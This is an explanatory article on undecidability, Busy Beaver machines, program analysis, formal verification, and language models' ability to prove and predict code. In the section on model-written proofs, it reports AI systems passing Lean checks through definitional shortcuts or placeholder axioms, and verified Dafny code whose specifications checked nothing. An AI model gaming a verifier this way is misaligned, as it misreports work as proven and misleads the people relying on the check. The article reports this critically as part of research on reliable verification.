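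The rate at which running time grows with the input meets both requirements on Turing machines with one tape, though apparently not on machines with several. So no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time grows no faster than n log n, the rate of a good sorting method on n items, although an algorithm can decide whether a program stays within a fixed limit of 100 steps.

Baldan and colleagues also generalise Kleene's recursion theorem. Their result implies that any program that rewrites other programs leaves the growth rate of at least one program's running time unchanged, even if it is free to change what the programs compute. No optimiser can therefore reduce that growth rate for every program.

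Relations between variables are undecidable even in a very small language, whose programs can set a variable to 0, to another variable, or to another variable plus 1, and can test whether a variable equals another variable or a constant. No algorithm can decide for all such programs whether an equation such as 2x − 3y = 1 holds whenever execution reaches a given line, or whether a variable can be 0 there, which matters before a division. The equations are undecidable because of the tests. If a program has no tests and may take either branch at every fork, Karr's algorithm finds all the linear equations that hold.

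The 2021 paper also shows that false alarms, warnings about faults that no run can produce, are unavoidable for a sound verifier. Suppose a verifier V always finishes, and certifies a program only if it never returns 0. By the recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text, so someone can write this program for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
B(x):
    if V certifies the text of B:  return 0
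    else:                          return x + 1
```

If V certified B, B would return 0 and V would be unsound. So V doesn't certify B, and B computes x + 1, which is never 0, so the warning about B is a false alarm. The same construction works if x + 1 is replaced by any other computable function that never returns 0, so every such function has a program that V wrongly rejects. Baldan and colleagues prove a general version with infinitely many wrong rejections. They conclude that a rejection alone gives no certain information, because the rejected program could compute anything.

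B is a contrived program, though, and we can't infer from the theorem how often false alarms occur in code that people write. Analysers that produce some false alarms can still be very useful.

### Real machines are finite

All these proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory and no further input has only finitely many states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

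Checking every state works well for small machines. A controller with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 states, and a laptop can go through all of them. But one kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks, because it has to store a copy of the machine's memory plus another 8,192 bits to count up to 2^8192.

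The behaviour of real machines is decidable in principle, but this gives no usable method for ordinary software. A practical method for large programs has to exploit some regularity in them, so it works only for programs that have that regularity.

### Languages in which every program halts

Programmers can also avoid the halting problem by restricting what they write. Suppose the only way to repeat code in a language is a loop whose number of passes is fixed before it starts. Every program in that language halts, so an algorithm can decide whether a program returns 0 on input 0 by running it and checking the output. The factorial of x is still easy to compute, with a loop that repeats x times.

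One limitation of a language in which every program finishes is that it can't express its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and let I(p, x) be the interpreter running program p on input x. Then the language could also express the function d(x) = I(x, x) + 1. Given its own text, d would return I(d, d) + 1. But I(d, d) is the value d returns on its own text, so that value would have to be one more than itself. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because d never finishes when given its own text. Here d must finish, so the interpreter can't exist in the language. A language of this kind therefore has no counterpart to McCarthy's `eval`, a Lisp interpreter written in Lisp.

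Questions about all inputs also remain undecidable. For any ordinary program p and input x, the restricted language can express a function that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and returns 0 if p has halted by then and 1 if it hasn't. This function always finishes because it runs p for only n steps. It returns 1 for every n exactly when p never halts on x.

A time limit has a similar effect in an ordinary programming language. A server that cancels every request after 30 seconds will never hang on one, but it will also cancel requests that would have finished in 31 seconds.

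### One program at a time

The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be easy to analyze. The factorial loop from the previous section halts for every integer x ≥ 0, because x falls by 1 on each pass until it reaches 0. For one fixed program and input, the halting question is decidable in a trivial sense. Either a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

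Deciding whether a short program halts can be as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds an exception. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Turing machine can do this with only 25 states, the lines of the machine's table that the first section called conditions. A proof that this machine runs forever would also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

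A 744-state Turing machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis he had developed with the language model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof assistant Lean confirmed the proof's formal validity the next day. If so, the machine never halts, and undecidability did not prevent this from being proved.

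For any fixed set of axioms, however, there are individual machines that nobody can use those axioms to prove will halt or run forever. One such machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this using ZF. A proof would require trusting stronger axioms.

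### The five-state Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver problem, posed by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, explores how small a program can be and still be hard to analyze. It concerns Turing machines with n states and the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape of zeros. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that eventually halts. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts from that tape by checking whether it runs for more than S(n) steps. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore decide halting, so no such algorithm exists.

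Individual values can still be found. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published the proof for four states in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. The candidate was a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. This is the entire program:

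| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, go to B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

Nothing in the table suggests that the machine will run for 47 million steps. The run is easier to follow at a higher level, as Brubaker explains in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. In 1993 Pascal Michel proved that the machine in effect starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The values go 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, and the fifteenth, 12,284, is the first to leave remainder 2.

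Proving that this machine holds the record required accounting for every other five-state machine, and there are about 16.7 trillion possible tables. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to 181,385,789 by filling in an entry only when a run reaches it, and by ignoring machines that differ only in the names of their states. They then applied a series of deciders, algorithms that each recognise some family of halting or non-halting machines. Most of these look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and can't be left by taking a step. Such a set works as an invariant, so a machine that has one never halts.

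The deciders failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step.

The proof came in 2024, 35 years after the machine was discovered and 62 years after Radó posed the problem. Much of the work came from an online project that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors had no academic position. One of them, known as mxdys, put the whole argument into the proof assistant Coq, including the enumeration of the machines.

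Earlier work had been hard to trust. Brady had examined the last four-state machines through printouts of their runs, and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines undecided, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. With the Coq proof, a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the claim. Coq checks the rest in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

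### Antihydra

With six states, the known methods run into open mathematics. The best-known obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, found in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short Python program that halts exactly when the machine does. Without its comments, it amounts to this:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h is even:  c = c + 2
    else:          c = c - 1
    h = h + h / 2, with the half rounded down
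```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and c starts at 0 and then becomes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The program halts if odd values of h ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one.

Researchers have simulated about 275 billion passes through this loop, and c was above 137 billion at the end. If each new h were odd or even with equal chance, the probability of c ever falling back to -1 would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000. But the values of h are determined by the number 8, and nobody has proved that they keep behaving like coin flips. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can assign probability 1 to a machine halting when a proof shows that it doesn't.

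Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem from 1937. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. The two problems seem hard for similar reasons, but Brubaker points out that solving one would not automatically solve the other.

John Conway proved in 1972 that, for a general class of such rules, no algorithm can decide whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. This doesn't rule out a proof of whether Antihydra halts, just as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. As of late October 2026, it was still unknown whether Antihydra halts.

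Antihydra is one of many undecided six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 1,303 of them on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) applied a system based on Google's Gemini models to these machines. The system simulates a machine, looks for patterns on the tape, conjectures arithmetic rules that summarise many steps at once, and tries to prove them in Lean. For eleven machines with no earlier documented analysis, it found and proved rules similar to those for Antihydra. Each of the eleven now has an exact, compact description, but whether any of them halts is still unknown, so even a correct high-level account of a program may leave a simple question about it open.

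### Whether people are exempt

Nobody has shown that people can always understand a program when an algorithm fails to. If a person followed a fixed method, someone could write it as a program, and the diagonal argument would produce a case on which it fails. People can also invent new methods, as the Busy Beaver researchers did for their 13 exceptional machines. But a program can also search for new methods, and neither is guaranteed to find one that works for the next machine.

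People face the same limit when a program can react to their predictions. Suppose D sends its own text to an expert, waits for a prediction of what it will do, and then does the opposite. Any prediction the expert sends will be wrong, even if the expert fully understands how D works.

### A program that analyses itself

The diagonal argument, which applies D to its own text, shows that no program can correctly predict, in finite time, what every program will do, because some programs use the prediction to do the opposite. For example, a program that computes a prediction of its own output and then returns that number plus 1 always makes the prediction wrong. The argument still allows some programs to predict themselves, since a program that returns the predicted number unchanged makes the prediction right.

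Programs can therefore analyze themselves in many ways. A program can obtain its own text and count the loops in it, or carry a proof that it halts. A verifier that checks for out-of-bounds array accesses can correctly certify its own source code. To be sound, the verifier must reject some harmless programs, but its own code need not be among them.

A program that tried to predict its own behaviour by simulating its whole run would never finish, like the self-interpreting program in the first section. It can still use a shortcut if its behaviour has a pattern. For example, a program about to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to predict the result, 500,000,500,000, without doing the additions. Michel's rules for the five-state machine are a similar shortcut. No general method finds a shortcut for every program that has one, and some programs may have none.

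To replace its own code safely, a program has to check the new version first. If the new version could be any program, Rice's theorem implies that no method can approve exactly the versions that behave as intended. The program can still be safe if it is allowed to reject some good versions. For example, it could accept only versions that come with a proof it can check, as in a design called a Gödel machine.

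### Runs that can simply be executed

Undecidability doesn't explain mistakes about a single run that halts. The factorial program takes eleven steps from x = 3 and leaves 6 in y. If a person or a language model predicts 5, the cause is an error such as losing track of a variable or misreading a rule of the language. Executing the program gives the right answer. This also works for the five-state Busy Beaver, because a modern computer can easily simulate its 47,176,870 steps.

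In practice, a program may run too long for anyone to find out whether it halts by running it. The longest-running six-state Turing machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers 2^2^2^... in which the number of 2s is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could carry out that many steps, so researchers had to prove that the machine halts without running it to the end.

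## How program analysers and proofs get partial answers

A program analyser reads a program and reports on its behaviour, for example on whether it can ever divide by zero. Since no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, an analyser that always finishes must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a real fault or answer "unknown". Its designers can choose which. A tool could avoid missing faults by warning about every division, or avoid false alarms by never warning, but it would be useless either way. A tool's usefulness depends on how much ordinary code it gets right.

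### Intervals in place of values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot invented in the 1970s, covers all runs of a program at once by replacing exact values with descriptions of them. One simple description is an interval such as [2, 5], which stands for every whole number from 2 to 5. If x is in [2, 5] before `x = x + 1`, it is in [3, 6] afterwards. Where two branches meet, the analyser joins their intervals into one that covers both. Jeon's lecture slides (2025) define this join as the interval from the smaller lower bound to the larger upper bound. Joining [1, 3] and [7, 9] gives [1, 9], which includes 5 although neither branch can produce 5.

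Loops need more care. Take a counter that runs from 0 to 100:

```
1  x = 0
2  while x < 100:
3      x = x + 1
```

At line 2 the analyser looks for an invariant, in this case an interval that contains x every time execution reaches that line. It begins with [0, 0]. One pass through the loop gives [1, 1], and the join of the two is [0, 1]. Later passes give [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on, until the interval stops growing at [0, 100]. This is no quicker than running the program. Cousot (2009) introduces the subject with a loop that sets x to 1 and then adds 1 forever, for which the interval would never stop growing.

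The remedy is widening. The analyser compares the old interval with the new one, and replaces any bound that has moved outwards with infinity. For the counter, this works as follows:

1. Line 2 begins with [0, 0], and after one pass the join is [0, 1]. The upper bound has moved, so widening gives [0, ∞].
2. The test `x < 100` lets only [0, 99] into the loop, and line 3 turns that into [1, 100]. The join with the starting value is [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞], so [0, ∞] covers every run and the search can stop.
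3. Narrowing replaces the infinite bound with the one that step 2 produced, which leaves [0, 100].
4. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so afterwards x is in [100, 100].

The analyser would do the same amount of work if the limit were a billion. Narrowing is safe because step 2 started from an interval that covered every possible x at line 2, so its result covers them all too. Without narrowing, the analyser could conclude only that x is in [100, ∞] after the loop. In *Exercises on Range Analysis with Widening/Narrowing, with Solutions*, Sutre places an assertion that x is below 150 after a similar loop. Widening alone would raise a false alarm on that assertion, and narrowing removes it.

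### A division that is always safe

Other false alarms remain after narrowing. Suppose x is in [-5, 5] and the program computes `100 / (x*x + 1)`. To multiply two intervals, the analyser multiplies each end of one by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. This gives [-25, 25] for x*x. Adding 1 gives [-24, 26], which contains 0, so the analyser warns about a division by zero. But a square is never negative, so the divisor is always at least 1. The false alarm arises because the multiplication rule treats the two factors as unrelated, so it allows the product -5 × 5, which can't occur when both factors are x.

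A special rule for squares gives [0, 25] and removes the warning, but the warning returns if the program copies x into y and divides by `x*y + 1`. The analyser could instead split the range of x into [-5, -1], [0, 0] and [1, 5] before the copy and treat each part separately, so that none of the three products is negative. This triples the work for one variable and produces 59,049 cases for ten. The analyser could also record relations such as y = x alongside the intervals, which takes more time and memory. Each repair removes one kind of false alarm, but no finite list of repairs removes every kind.

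Such repairs work best when the programs are similar. Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, has proved that Airbus control software is free of certain errors.

### Features that analysers skip

For large programs in general-purpose languages, most tool builders give up soundness on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, says the dominant practice is to treat soundness as an engineering choice. It calls an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately mishandles a few features known to experts. Smaragdakis, a co-author, lists the usual ones in his slides: `eval`, code loaded while the program runs, C's long jumps between functions, and reflection (here, calling parts of a program by names it computes at run time). He adds that published soundness proofs are for a limited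 language without these features.

Some analysers are soundy rather than sound because features like `eval` cause too many false alarms in a sound analysis. A soundy analyser assumes that code it can't determine does little or nothing, so a result of "no fault found" holds only if that code is harmless. The features it handles this way are largely those that let a program bring in or select code while it runs, so it is weakest on programs that modify themselves.

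Researchers have tried to fix these gaps one at a time, with limited success. A study of Android analysers presented at ISSTA (2024) concluded that no existing approach significantly improved soundness, including one tool built to handle reflection and another built to find every callback (a function called by the operating system rather than by the app). Android apps also have many places where execution can begin, and an analyser that misses one may never examine the code that runs from there.

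### One path at a time

Symbolic execution, which Sui (2026), in *Foundations of Abstract Interpretation*, sets against abstract interpretation, keeps the paths through a program separate. The tool runs the program with symbols for inputs and collects the conditions under which execution takes each path. Consider this function:

```
def f(x, y):
    if x == 2 * y:
        if x > y + 10:
            fail()
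```

To reach `fail()`, the inputs to `f(x, y)` must satisfy x = 2y and x > y + 10. Random 32-bit inputs meet the first condition about once in four billion tries. A symbolic executor collects both conditions from the code and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. The solver might return x = 22 and y = 11. That answer is a witness, since anyone can confirm the failure by running `f(22, 11)`. If the solver instead proves that no values satisfy both conditions, no run can take that path.

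Analysing each path separately also avoids some false alarms. Suppose one branch sets d to 1, the other sets it to -1, and the program then divides by d. An interval analysis joins the two values into [-1, 1], which includes 0, so it warns of a possible division by zero. A symbolic executor checks d = 1 and d = -1 each on its own path and finds no fault in either.

Symbolic execution becomes slow when a program has many paths. A program with 30 `if` statements in a row, each testing a different input, has 2^30 (1,073,741,824) paths. At a thousand paths a second, exploring them all takes over twelve days, and with 40 such statements it takes about 35 years. An interval analyser goes through each of the 60 branches in the 30-`if` program only once, because it merges the results after every `if`. Loops are worse for symbolic execution, since each possible number of passes is another path. Tools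 usually stop after some number of passes or some amount of time, and the lack of reported errors then doesn't prove that the unexplored paths are free of them. The solver can also run out of time on a single path, which makes the answer for that path "unknown".

### Proving a program against a specification

Intervals are too crude to express that a program adds up numbers correctly. For that, someone has to write a specification, usually as a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the program must then deliver. Here is a program that sums the numbers from 1 to n:

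```
requires n >= 0
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        i = i + 1
        s = s + i
ensures s = n(n + 1)/2
```

The proof depends on an invariant for the top of the loop: s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. The proof has four parts.

1. At the start, s and i are 0. The equation reads 0 = 0, and i ≤ n follows from the precondition.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and i < n, so the loop runs once more. The new i is i + 1, which is still at most n. The new s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the equation holds for the new values.
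3. When the loop ends, i is at least n. The invariant says it is at most n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.
4. The loop does end, because n - i falls by 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.

These few lines cover every n from 0 upwards. The precondition is needed because with n = -3 the loop never runs and s stays 0, while the formula gives 3. The invariant must also be strong enough to prove the postcondition. "s is never negative" is true at the top of the loop, but it is too weak for this.

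Verification tools leave finding the invariant, which takes insight, to the program's author and check the four steps mechanically. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and the material that makes up the proof. In Dafny, a language built for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the author writes invariants and other hints into the code, and a solver tries to complete the proof. If the solver fails, the program may still be correct, so a failure is another form of the answer "unknown". In the proof assistant Lean, the author uses commands called tactics to build a proof, which serves as a witness for a claim about all runs, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

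### Comparing a new version with the old

Suppose a programmer replaces the loop above with `return n*(n + 1)/2` and wants to know whether the program still does what it did before. If integers can be of any size, the proof just given shows that both versions return the same result for every n ≥ 0. They return different results at n = -3, which matters only if some caller passes negative numbers.

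The loop and its replacement also give different results on a real machine. In signed 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, the loop is correct up to n = 65,535. The replacement multiplies before it divides, and its product is already too large at n = 46,341, though every test with a smaller n would pass. At n = 46,341, the loop returns 1,073,767,311 and the replacement returns -1,073,716,337.

A tool can compare two versions of a program by running both on the same symbolic n and asking a solver for a value on which the results differ. This question is decidable for code that has no loops and uses fixed-size numbers. If the code has loops, proving that the versions agree requires an invariant that relates their states, which can be easy to find for a small edit. If the only change is from `s + i` to `i + s`, it is enough to show that s and i have the same values in both versions on every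 pass through the loop, without knowing the formula for the sum or what the program is for.

This makes equivalence the most convenient specification for an edit that shouldn't change behaviour, though an equivalent new version also keeps the old one's faults. Most edits are supposed to change something, and checking that the new version differs only where it should requires a precise statement of the intended difference.

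Tests are a poor substitute for such a statement. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 real issues in Python projects, each with a human fix and a set of hidden tests. The model's patches passed the tests for 85.0% of the issues. A language model then looked for new tests that the human fix passed and the model's patch failed. Excluding the patches for which it found such a test lowered the figure to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the patches that passed the hidden tests behaved differently from the human fix on some input. Ma and colleagues treat each difference as evidence of an error, but some may be harmless, since a bug report can leave part of the behaviour unspecified.

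### A verified operating-system kernel

For decades, the main objection to program proofs was the amount of work they took. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 its developers reported a machine-checked proof that its C code follows a specification of what the kernel should do. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for every line verified. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools.

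The result, published in *seL4*, still assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's binary code implements the meaning of the C code. According to the blog microkerneldude, this rules out damage from a faulty compiler and the possibility that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers read the rules of C differently.

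Independent evidence suggests that such proofs prevent bugs. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random test programs. In early 2011, the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had revealed no wrong output code, after about six CPU-years of testing. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

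### Proofs written by language models

Language models have very quickly changed how much work proofs take. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. There were more than 2,000 tasks in each language, and most required a single function. A model usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

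| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

A year later, such rates are out of date for tasks of this size. VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust, each with a specification and correct code. In the original evaluation, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems, with one attempt at each. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) translated the code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

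One of the problems is to reverse the digits of an integer. The code keeps a pair of numbers, which hold the digits still to be moved and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and then (0, 321). The model's invariant was that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the specified answer. The model found this without seeing the benchmark's own proof, and completed about 150 lines of Lean in about two minutes with three official checks.

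Serbanuta and colleagues report on their own company's tool, and their result isn't directly comparable with 13.95%. Their agents used a newer model, could run Lean without limit and had up to 40 official checks per theorem. To separate these effects from the switch to Lean, the team also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt, so feedback from the checker accounts for much of the success. The published Verus proofs may also have been in the model's training data, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

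The best systems still struggle with harder material. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built around Anthropic's Fable 5 that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, one of the task sets Bursuc's team had used. The researchers then generated new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, where a proof has to deal with overflow, failed operations and changes to memory. Given 30 minutes per statement, the prover proved 1,054 of 2,000. The generator made some of the statements false on purpose, so even a perfect prover could not prove them all.

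Size is another obstacle. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the code and prove every specification, and the best one fully succeeded on 27 repositories. Many of the failures involved properties that span several modules. The agents tended to work on one specification at a time and did not build a library of intermediate results. On the harder repositories, rewriting one part of the code also broke proofs elsewhere.

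### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so even if proofs keep getting easier to produce, they won't be enough for machines to establish what any useful program does. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with the postcondition that the result is at least 0. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this postcondition, and a verifier will accept the proof, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

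A better postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every item, but it allows the function to return 1,000,000 for that list. Requiring the result to be in the list as well rules this out. No result can satisfy both requirements when the list is empty, so the specification also needs a precondition that the list has at least one item. An overly strict precondition is just as dangerous, because if no input can satisfy it, every program meets the specification.

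The postcondition can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The method's example prompt had not included one either. For those samples, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the function returns the right answer. The code could still be correct, but the acceptance rate is very weak evidence that it is. In the team's own system, which requires every verified component to refer to a separate specification, 11.48% of the verified samples on one set of Rust tasks and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests.

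Lean sometimes accepts model-written proofs that skip the intended work. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. In another, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Checkers can stop much of this by fixing the theorem statement in advance and rejecting any proof that relies on unapproved axioms, as Serbanuta's and Ganguly's teams do. These rules guarantee a real proof of the given statement, but that statement may not express what was intended.

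Most tests of verified programming supply the specification, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, so they don't measure this risk. SWE-Proof is an exception. It includes a formal specification for each of its 500 issues, so Ma and colleagues could compare agents that received one with agents that had to write their own. Across three verification systems, a correct specification raised the share of issues that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. When the model wrote its own specification and verified its code against that, it did no better than without verification.

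Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from an issue passed an audit. The most common failure was to describe some of the required behaviour correctly and omit the rest. If a fix involves three functions and the specification covers only two, it doesn't constrain the third. The auditors were also language models, so the 56% is an estimate, but VeriContest's first results were similar. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92.18% of the problems but an acceptable specification for only 48.31%, without the repeated feedback that later made the proofs easy.

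Proofs that take little effort to produce help find bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code violates it, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. For SWE-Proof, each specification had to reject the original faulty code and most versions of the fixed code into which one small change had been introduced. Checks like these can show that a specification is too weak or contradicts itself, but not that it includes everything the user wanted, because that exists only as informal text, examples and unstated expectations.

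### What the proof assumes about the machine

Even with a perfect specification, the program in the proof may differ from the program that runs. The proof for summing 1 to n assumed integers without a size limit, so for 32-bit integers it would also need n ≤ 65,535 in its precondition. Bentley's proof of binary search made the same assumption. The Lean translation that Serbanuta and colleagues use avoids it by treating overflow as an explicit failure that the proof must rule out. They also ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust original, which is good evidence for the translation but not a proof that it is correct.

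Python programs raise a larger difficulty, because SWE-Proof's verifiers don't work directly on the repository's code. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each side to touch one. The proof is about a short Lean program, and the evidence that a Python patch does the same thing comes from tests and the judgement of language models. The Lean program also calls an existing function that returns the points of the plot. The proof assumes, as an axiom, that in one mode this function returns exactly the original points in order. Ma and colleagues checked such axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. If a later update changes the function, Lean will still accept the proof, because the axiom is still in the file, but the proof will no longer describe the program that runs.

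## How well language models predict what code does

Language models predict what code will do whenever they review a change, explain a bug or judge that a rewrite is safe. Nothing checks these predictions, whereas a proof checker can reject a model's proof if it is wrong. The best models are now very good at predicting what a program does in a single short run, but they are much less reliable on longer runs or questions about more than one run.

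### Writing code and predicting it

A language model can write a binary search by reproducing a pattern that occurs thousands of times in its training text, without working out the value of any variable. To predict what a particular binary search returns, it has to follow the actual code, including any character that departs from the pattern. For example, a version with `<` in place of `<=` in its loop condition looks almost the same as a correct one. A model that recognises the algorithm and answers from memory will predict that this version finds 7 in an array containing only 7, but the code returns -1. An ordinary interpreter runs any program correctly, although it can't write one.

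Most tests of coding models measure how well they write code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* that a model can pass such tests by knowing libraries and recalling patterns, as well as by reasoning about what the code does. To measure reasoning more directly, they took source files from more than 1,600 public repositories and added a short driver to each that calls its functions. They then ran the programs and recorded which function called which. A model had to list those calls from the source code alone.

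The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 81.9% of the calls that took place (R), but only 65.8% of the calls it listed were real (P). Its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low, averaged 72.9% across three languages. By comparison, leading models solve over 90% of the small HumanEval tasks. Some of Opus's errors were calls that appear in the code but are on branches the run never took.

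Other errors were in notation, such as giving a class name as the function called. Training on the benchmark's 8,454 practice programs raised an open 32-billion-weight model's score from 46.6% to 71.2%, so unfamiliarity with the task probably explains part of the gap.

### Why long runs need written steps

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, usually a few dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer can do an enormous number of calculations at once, but it needs the output of the layer below, so the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the token.

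Each step in a program's run may need the result of the step before. The factorial loop takes 11 steps when x starts at 3 and 3,002 when x starts at 1,000. A network with a hundred layers can't work through 3,002 dependent steps one by one before it writes its first token.

A model can instead write out the trace, with one row for each step. It reads the earlier rows as it writes each new one. Writing the row for step 7 is a small calculation that needs only the program and the row for step 6. The text holds the program's state, and a longer run takes more text. Models that reason at length before answering can do the same in a looser form.

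A model can still answer correctly without written steps when a computation has a shortcut, such as the formula for the sum of the first n numbers. A network can also merge some steps, such as "add 2" and "add 3" into "add 5". If no such shortcut exists or the model hasn't learned it, an immediate answer is a guess.

Writing out the steps also lets errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 11 steps without a mistake about 99% of the time, but 3,002 steps only about 5% of the time. Real models can sometimes correct a mistake, so this is only a rough guide.

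### From scratchpads to execution traces

Work on this kind of prediction is older than today's language models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites *Learning to Execute*, a 2014 paper by Zaremba and Sutskever on neural networks that interpret artificial programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that models evaluated programs better when they could write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, made output prediction a standard test. For each function, the model must either give the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output.

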